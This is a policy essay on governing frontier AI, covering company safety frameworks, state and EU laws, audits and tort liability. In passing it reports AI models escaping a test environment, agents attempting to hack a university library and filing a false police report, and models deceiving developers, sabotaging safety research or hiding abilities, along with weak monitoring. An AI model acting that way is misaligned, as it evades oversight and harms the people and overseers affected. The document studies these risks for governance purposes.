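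The 11 companies given those zeros may still have guarded their models. The researchers could score only public evidence, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences to thieves. Certain promises also suited some signatories poorly, because they mainly build products on other companies' models. Still, a company could let an outside expert inspect its security and publish the conclusion without the details. Wang and her co-authors recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify. Without such disclosure, outsiders cannot tell whether a company kept its promise.

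Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, examined what the later safety frameworks commit companies to do. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria covering how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern their decisions. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

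The researchers deliberately set an aspirational standard based on industries with decades of practice, so these scores are better than they look. A fairer benchmark is the best provisions that AI companies already have on each criterion. A company that copied all these provisions would score 54%, three times the median.

The gap is widest on governance, where a company that copied the best provisions would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. This undermines part of the case for flexibility. Risk officers, internal auditors and board risk committees have long existed in banking and other industries, so AI companies cannot say these practices have yet to be developed. That excuse is much stronger for risk analysis, where even the best provisions combined would score only 39%.

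Companies did better at saying how they decide whether to develop or release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least half marks. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

The study has its own weaknesses. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers also scored the companies' documents rather than their behaviour, so a careful company with a thin document could score below a careless one with a detailed document.

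Ratings that cover more than companies' frameworks rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas the rating site AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, which also looks beyond frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade, a C+. None of these ratings gives any company a high mark, which fits with the decline in transparency scores between 2024 and 2025.

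### Promises that companies changed or missed

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, which allowed a comparison of the wording before and after.

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: updating its argument that a model is safe | The argument "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
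| Google DeepMind: AI that speeds up AI research | A threshold of, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| xAI: outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to outside testing | No such commitment |
| xAI: telling law enforcement about threats | A commitment to notify "immediately" | "we may notify" |

Some of these changes may be harmless, because a company can simplify a document while strengthening its practices. But neither company published a clear justification with the changes, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or just wanted more freedom.

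xAI also missed a promise outright. Its framework committed it to share the results of its safety evaluations, but in July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. It published one the following month. An early draft of xAI's framework had included specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final version, published after the model's release, left them out. xAI had called the earlier document a draft, so it broke no settled rule. Even so, a threshold that disappears after a model crosses it offers little protection.

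Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models. The company told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", and published a card some weeks later. That explanation would be reasonable for a model limited to a few testers, but the public could already use this one.

Anthropic made the most important change. It had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, even if that meant stopping alone. Version 3 of its framework, published in February 2026, removed the promise to stop alone. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the less careful ones would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe.

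Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining itself at length, unlike the other two companies. Its argument may be right, but any company could make it about almost any burdensome promise. The argument applies most strongly when competition is fiercest, which is when the promise would have mattered most. It also fits poorly with the Seoul commitment not to develop a model whose risks the company cannot control, because that commitment made no exception for what rivals were doing.

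### What METR could confirm about Anthropic

Version 3 also committed Anthropic to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic concluded in one of these reports that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, published a review of that claim in October 2026.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe, a reason that will weaken as they improve. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

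METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring, even if the overall conclusion was correct.

Anthropic deserves some credit for giving a critical reviewer unflattering material it could have withheld. The episode also suggests that the Accord's outside audits will depend heavily on access. An auditor who sees only public information may miss the same problem, and even one who finds it may report only to the board.

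### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry responded to public alarm with a shared set of promises before AI companies did. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care, under which members agreed to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In its early years the programme had no outside audits and no explicit penalties for members who ignored the codes.

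In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They compared toxic emissions from member and non-member chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using figures that federal law required factories to report. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and adjusted for each factory's size and line of business.

King and Lenox found no evidence that joining the programme made companies clean up faster. Members seemed to improve more slowly than non-members, and companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to join. King and Lenox attribute this to the lack of penalties, which lets poor performers benefit from the programme's good name while doing little of the work.

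Membership was voluntary, so companies that joined may have differed from the rest in ways the data did not capture. Emissions are also only one measure of success. A later study by Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), found that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants. An explosion at a factory does much of its damage to the company that owns it, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If the same holds for AI, companies will keep promises that protect themselves, such as guarding their model weights, better than promises that mainly protect other people.

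Two differences from early Responsible Care should help the Accord. It requires outside audits, and its six signatories are too well known to go unnoticed the way a small chemical firm could. But they also compete in a faster-moving market, whereas Responsible Care's members did not worry that a few months' delay would lose them theirs.

King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because a law already required both to report their emissions every year. AI companies publish no equivalent figures on a common scale, so nobody can yet repeat the study on the Accord.

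## The case for binding duties before harm

Much of the case for binding duties is that a law applies to companies that would never have volunteered and makes them produce records that outsiders can check. The emissions figures that King and Lenox relied on, for example, existed because a law required them.

Google and xAI had both promised to report on their models, yet each released a major model without a model card. SB 53 now requires a large developer to publish such a report by the time it releases the model, so a company that did the same today would risk a fine.

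A law can also help careful companies. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development on its own because less careful rivals might continue. That concern would be much weaker if a law made those rivals stop too, although a developer outside the law's reach could still continue.

Binding duties also work without a victim, which matters most for disasters so large that no company could pay for the damage afterwards.

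### "Trust but verify"

Legislators know less about frontier models than the companies do, and the models change quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, calls the result an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too soon, or leave the public exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is an attempt to escape the dilemma by making companies produce the evidence that legislators will need to write later rules.

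SB 53 follows an approach called "trust but verify." Bommasani and colleagues used that name in the report that California's governor commissioned after he vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they hold most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose those practices and the evidence behind them, which government bodies then check. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, supports a similar approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

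So far California has trusted AI developers much more than it has checked their claims. SB 53 requires no outside audit, and large developers send the state only summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Ziosi and colleagues regard the law as a critical first step, but want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

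### What four laws require

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, on condition that the legislature amend it. The two states' bills had initially differed widely, but the amendment, which became law in March 2026, aligned New York's law with California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes it as the first American law to require independent audits of AI developers' safety practices.

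The European Union's AI Act covers many kinds of AI. For frontier models, a code of practice describes how developers can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code. Meta declined, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies.

The table below mostly follows a comparison by METR. The fines for New York and the European Union come from the laws themselves.

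| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, with some exceptions; no revenue test |
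| Safety framework | Published, and binding on the company | Same, but more detailed | Same as California | Sent to the EU's AI Office; a public summary where needed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, on compliance | No annual audit, but outside evaluators should test most new models |
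| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Similar to California | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later | August 2, 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 |

*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the differences between the two states' laws minor but meaningful. New York's original bill was more ambitious. It required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The final law, like California's, concentrates on disclosure.

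Illinois adds some of the missing verification. The auditor must understand frontier model safety, have no financial interest in the developer and receive the same pay whatever the audit finds. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report online and to give state officials the redacted copy. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, auditors report only to the company's board.

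The European code has the most substantive requirements. Before selling a model in the EU, a developer that has signed the code must send the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The code also recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before its release. But the public may see less than in California, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only when doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules only since August, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly it will.

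A short reporting deadline achieves little if few events count as incidents. Under SB 53, most reportable incidents involve actual harm, usually death or injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Most near misses therefore go unreported, and OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face seems to have fallen outside the definition too. Europe has a similar problem. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty there depends on how regulators read one definition. LawAI suspects this uncertainty is partly why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software code repository.

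### How SB 53 makes a framework enforceable

The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets danger thresholds, protects model weights and manages risks from internal use, but the company decides what to promise on each.

The penalty for breaking a published framework depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. A company that misleads the public about following its framework has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

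A company may rewrite its framework whenever it likes, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Google DeepMind and xAI, which loosened their frameworks without clearly explaining why, could still make those changes but would now have to give reasons. The 30 days seem to run from the change, so a company might loosen a rule, release a model under the looser version and explain the change afterwards.

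The bill was stronger until its last weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written six days after the final amendments, lists changes that lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. They:

- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million
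- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections
- made risk assessments of internal models confidential, where companies would have had to publish them

Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, still opposed it, although some groups may not have had time to respond to the amendments.

The smaller penalty may matter less than it seems. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes and $10 million in about three hours, so neither fine would deter it by itself. The European maximum for the same company would be $900 million. A large developer in California probably has more to fear from an investigation or an official finding that it broke its own safety rules than from the fine. The dropped audits are arguably the greater loss, because they would have helped the state discover violations.

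### The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Both disputes depend on documents that OpenAI wrote.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards meant to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

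OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the point in the safety report that accompanied the model, so outsiders saw the clarification only once the model was released. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said he did not find the original wording ambiguous.

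The evidence about autonomy was also disputed. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

In its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but it applied the cybersecurity safeguards anyway. It also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, yet it decided that the extra safeguards were unnecessary. This inconsistency weakens OpenAI's defence but does not prove a violation.

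In May, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI uses it to sort models into three tiers of risk for each of three categories, which are cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, and loss of control. OpenAI has not yet defined tiers for a fourth category, harmful manipulation.

Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that by September OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project counted at least three violations. It noted that OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which does not cover loss of control. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment.

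OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements. Some of the wording helps OpenAI's case, because the company promised to use risk tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and described most of the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory".

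OpenAI is firmer in other passages, where it wrote that it currently estimates the likelihood and severity of loss-of-control harms and reviews the tiers in each category before accepting a risk. SB 53 requires a summary of such assessments when a model comes out. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary if it assessed loss of control for these models, and it seems to have departed from its own framework if it didn't. A court might still decide that the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" excuses OpenAI.

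These disputes give companies a reason to make vague promises, since a precise promise lets critics spot a breach and the attorney general prove one. OpenAI designed its new framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and describes practices that go further in the Preparedness Framework. The documents refer to each other, so a court might read them together. If it does not, OpenAI can now break the promises in the Preparedness Framework with less legal risk than in February.

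The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating the February complaint. In September it served OpenAI with a subpoena about the Hugging Face incident and the company's other model operations. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the department is monitoring whether the wider industry complies with state law. California sued OpenAI in November. The title page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53, so the case may leave open how strictly a company must follow its own framework.

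### Outdated rules and empty compliance

Rules written for today's models may not suit later ones. All four laws identify frontier models by the computing power used in training, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that such criteria could quickly go out of date. It proposed regulating the large companies that build the models instead, as governments often do in financial services and insurance. SB 53 partly does this with its revenue test. California's Department of Technology must also recommend updated definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust who was covered.

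Acting too early is most dangerous when a law prescribes particular tests or safeguards. A duty to publish whatever tests a company runs can still work when testing methods change. This flexibility also means that a company can comply fully with SB 53 and still be unsafe, because the law sets no minimum standard for what a framework must achieve. Even the Illinois audits check only whether a company followed the required procedures, so an auditor could correctly report full compliance by a company whose plan is poor.

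Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes letting federal agencies set minimum standards based on the industry's best practices. Stelling and colleagues' scores suggest that regulators could demand much more from most companies just by requiring the best provisions that other companies already have.

### Amodei's stronger version

Anthropic backed all three state laws, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, now considers transparency insufficient. In a June 2026 essay, he compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wanted rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers. The rules would require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block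 dangerous AI* (2026).

In November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed legislation that would:

- make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory
- put evaluators inside the companies
- let the government block risky training
- make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

He opposes a general pause. Two of these proposals address problems that publication rules do little to address. Evaluators inside a company could see the kind of evidence that Anthropic left out of its public risk report, and the waiting period would apply even to models the company never released.

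The science may not be ready for all of this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines a similar plan from OpenAI and finds that the plan's most important requirements depend on things that do not exist yet, including ways to measure loss of control and a supply of certified assessors. In the policy framework it published alongside Amodei's June essay, Anthropic (2026) also concedes that frontier AI evaluation is a young discipline.

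Evaluation methods are immature, but that is a poor reason to keep evaluators out of companies, since watching companies work is one way to improve the methods. It is a better reason to be cautious about letting officials block training. An official without a reliable test might stop a safe model or approve a dangerous one, and approval could give the public false confidence.

### Who gains, and who checks

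David Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that established companies were seeking rules to protect themselves from competition. OpenAI has faced the same suspicion. In August 2026 it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity, although it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warning that the extra costs could become a "moat" around companies like OpenAI, though he added that the protections might still be necessary.

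OpenAI itself made the cost argument when it opposed state rules, telling California's governor in 2025, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

SB 53 as it stands gives incumbents little protection from new competitors. A developer that passes the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million a year must publish only a basic report on each model, report incidents, avoid misleading statements and respect its safety staff's whistleblower rights. The clause that sets the $1 million penalty doesn't apply to it. The greater risk may be that a well-funded start-up with little revenue trains a dangerous model under very light rules. The moat objection is stronger against Amodei's plan, because testing, resident evaluators and enforced waiting could be very expensive for a new company.

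States may also lack the staff to judge what companies send them. California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Experts who could help are also in demand at AI companies. Of the people who wrote or advised on Carnegie's November report, one has since joined the California office, one has gone to Anthropic and another to OpenAI. Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its law, which should help. Publishing frameworks and reports also lets outsiders do some of the checking. A small nonprofit, for example, noticed OpenAI's missing risk tiers.

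### Congress and the states

Many opponents of state laws want federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In some industries, a company can build different products for different states, but an AI company cannot afford to train a separate frontier model for each. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that any state rule that changes how a company trains its model will therefore affect users everywhere.

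That would be a serious problem if states imposed conflicting technical requirements, but so far they mostly require similar disclosures. One document can satisfy several governments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, serves as its framework in California and as the public summary that Europe's code calls for. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, despite federal opposition to state rules. Trump warned states in late 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

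The main federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Its rules for frontier models closely follow the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Institute for Law & AI says the bill would give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that would oversee transparency and independent audits. The bill would also override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though ArcaMax reports that the override would expire after three years.

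OpenAI wants Congress to write the state laws into federal law and then pre-empt the states, a plan it calls "reverse federalism". Anthropic would accept pre-emption only if the federal rules were at least as strict, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If they were, the public would lose little at first, but states could no longer strengthen their rules when a new danger appeared, as Illinois did by adding audits to California's model.

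Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) write that this could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump could still veto either.

### Federal control over releases

The federal government already controls some releases without such a law. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

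Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now need permission in practice. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

This power works much faster than SB 53. The Commerce Department took two models off the market, whereas California's attorney general would have to go to court to collect a $1 million fine. Someone who fears an imminent catastrophe might reasonably prefer the federal approach.

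When officials don't publish the standard they apply, companies cannot prepare for it, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials acted on evidence of danger or treated rival companies alike. An administration could also use this power to punish a company it disliked, or quietly stop using it. A statute could let officials act just as quickly while requiring them to publish their criteria, give reasons for each decision and defend those decisions in court. Amodei's proposed power to block training would need the same safeguards.

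## The case for enforcement after harm

A court that hears a lawsuit can work from facts that an official deciding whether to block a training run would have to guess. The injury has usually already happened, and both sides can present evidence about what the model did and what the company knew. Judges and juries make mistakes too, especially with hindsight, since a danger that seemed remote before a death can seem obvious afterwards.

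Companies that expect to pay for injuries also have a reason to prevent them, and they can choose how, so the government doesn't have to decide whether a longer test, a stricter filter or a delayed release would prevent the most harm for the money. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the main policy problem of frontier AI, which is that developers create risks for other people. He was responding to three researchers who saw a smaller role for lawsuits, as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrived.

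Lawsuits can also compensate the people who were hurt, which a fine under SB 53 does not do. They do not require legislators to have foreseen the injury. For example, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover a chatbot that contributes to one teenager's suicide, but his family can sue under legal principles that long predate chatbots.

### What a victim has to prove

Most of these cases fall under tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Some types of claim are harder to bring than others.

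**Negligence** is a failure to take reasonable care. The victim must show that the company owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and caused their injury as a result. Courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. A company that took reasonable care is not liable for negligence, even if someone was badly hurt.

Under **strict liability**, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from dynamite blasting. The owner or the blaster must pay for injuries even if they took reasonable precautions, because the law treats both activities as abnormally dangerous. Weil wants the same rule for frontier AI development. The rule normally applies to uncommon activities, however, and a great many people use AI every day. Weil could reply that very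 few companies train frontier models.

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defects, including dangerous designs and missing warnings. This liability is often strict, but courts deciding whether a design was defective commonly ask whether a safer one was practical, which resembles the test for negligence. In chatbot cases, the parties also dispute whether the software is a product.

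A **public nuisance** is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean water or safe streets. Governments have brought nuisance claims against polluters and opioid manufacturers. A court can order the defendant to stop the activity or repair the damage, so a nuisance claim can prevent future harm as well as address past harm.

### Shavell's four factors

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison between lawsuits and safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He identified four factors that decide which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. His companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), concludes that neither approach is always better. Regulators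 set imperfect rules because they lack information, while companies take too little care if they might avoid a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

One argument for liability is that frontier developers know far more about their models than officials do. However, the threat of a lawsuit only makes a company guard against dangers it recognises, so a company that mistakenly believes its model is safe will take too few precautions no matter how much it might owe. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report suggests that even a developer's own evidence can fall well short of ruling out a serious danger. A regulator that receives incident reports from every company may also notice a pattern that no single company could see.

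A large developer can pay for most ordinary injuries but not for a catastrophe, and this is probably the most serious problem with relying on lawsuits.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit also varies with the type of harm. A family suing over a chatbot often has a record of the conversations. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Such a record shows what the chatbot wrote, but the family must still prove that the chatbot contributed to the death. Victims of a pathogen would have much less evidence. Investigators might never identify who made it, and the maker might have used several models as well as textbooks.

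Liability has a clear advantage in administrative cost, because most of the expense arises only after someone has been hurt. A regulator must pay staff to inspect safe companies as well as dangerous ones. But lawsuits are expensive when they do happen. In a later survey, Shavell counts lawyers' fees, the time of the people involved and the running of the courts. Frontier AI developers are also few, so they are relatively cheap to supervise. By contrast, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that courts in nine states are now set to consider many of the same claims against the company.

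### The firm that cannot pay

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a model with a 0.2% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. A $2 billion precaution would cut that chance to 0.1%. Expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) would fall from $20 billion to $10 billion. Society would gain $10 billion for a cost of $2 billion, so the developer should take the precaution.

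Under strict liability, the developer would owe the full $10 trillion, but it cannot lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth. The precaution cuts its expected liability only from $2 billion to $1 billion. A developer that cares only about money will not spend $2 billion to save $1 billion. If there is also a 50% chance that victims cannot prove the model caused the harm, the precaution saves it only $500 million.

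The result is different for smaller harms that the developer can afford to pay for in full. Suppose the same developer's coding agent has a 2% chance of corrupting customers' records and causing $500 million of losses, and a $2 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce expected losses by $5 million, and the developer would save as much as society does because it would pay for all of the harm.

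| | Catastrophe | Corrupted records |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | $10 trillion | $500 million |
| Probability before and after the precaution | 0.2%, then 0.1% | 2%, then 1% |
| Cost of the precaution | $2 billion | $2 million |
| Expected harm avoided | $10 billion | $5 million |
| Expected liability avoided | $1 billion | $5 million |
| The same, with a 50% chance of escaping proof | $500 million | $2.5 million |
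| Does the developer take the precaution? | No | Yes, in both cases |

In the catastrophe, the limit on what the developer can pay matters more than the difficulty of proof. If the developer could pay the full $10 trillion, it would take the precaution even with a 50% chance of escaping liability, because it would still save $5 billion.

A negligence rule would help a little. A developer that took every reasonable precaution would owe nothing, so taking the precaution would save it the full $2 billion of expected liability, which is exactly what the precaution costs. But if there were any chance that its liability could not be proved, the developer would again expect to save money by skipping the precaution.

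A harm of $10 trillion is roughly equivalent to a million deaths valued at $10 million each, a little less than the figure some American agencies use when they weigh the benefits of safety rules. Weil also uses a million deaths as an example in Noema, and observes that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, it has no further financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets. Its leaders may still care a great deal, not least because they could be among the dead. In that case their own judgement protects the public, and the threat of a lawsuit adds little.

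### Weil's answer: charge for the near miss

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate, which he calls uninsurable risks. He proposes making a company pay for those risks earlier, when it causes a smaller, related accident. The court would award punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation, based on how much worse the accident could have been.

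Suppose the weakness behind the invented developer's 0.2% chance of catastrophe also creates a 20% chance of a smaller accident, in which a model escapes a test and does $100 million of damage before staff shut it down.

1. The catastrophe would leave $9 trillion of harm unpaid, because the developer has only $1 trillion. A 0.2% chance of that is worth $18 billion.
2. To charge the developer $18 billion on average through an accident with a 20% chance of happening, the court would have to award $90 billion in punitive damages after the accident. The developer could afford that.
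3. If the $2 billion precaution halves both chances, the developer's expected punitive damages fall by $9 billion. It also saves the original $1 billion.

The developer now saves $10 billion, the same amount that society gains, and it takes the precaution.

American law would have to change considerably to allow this. Weil's own summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, notes that victims generally have to prove negligence and that courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances. In California, for example, a plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. The Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. The award in the example is 900 times the compensation. Legislators could relax California's rule, but not the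 constitutional limit.

The award also depends on a forecast. To reach $90 billion, the court had to accept a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. If the true figure was 0.02%, the right award was $9 billion, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by a factor of ten. Weil's proposal therefore gives up part of what makes courts attractive, although the court would still have a real accident to study.

Companies might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of the large one. In the example, a cheap alarm that stopped escaped models from doing $100 million of damage might do nothing about a model capable of much worse. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this could be a problem. He proposes awarding the highest punitive damages for the kinds of accident that companies cannot easily prevent without also reducing the catastrophic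 risk. This is sensible in principle, but the court would have to estimate another difficult quantity. A company facing a $90 billion award would also have a strong reason to hide the accident.

Some disasters may come without any smaller accident first. In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks of this kind and cannot deal with racing between companies. If one company's progress pushes a rival to hurry and the rival causes a disaster, a court could not fairly make the first company pay.

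The proposal probably suits loss of control better than biological weapons, because AI agents have already given warning by misbehaving in minor ways, while a terrorist who gets help from a model may give none. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by four nonprofits, lists an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

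### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. A notice for his February 2026 talk at Harvard College (2026) describes requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Developers would pay premiums before any accident, and a good insurer would inspect their safety practices and charge less if they were strong. Insurance would also let victims collect more than the developer itself could pay.

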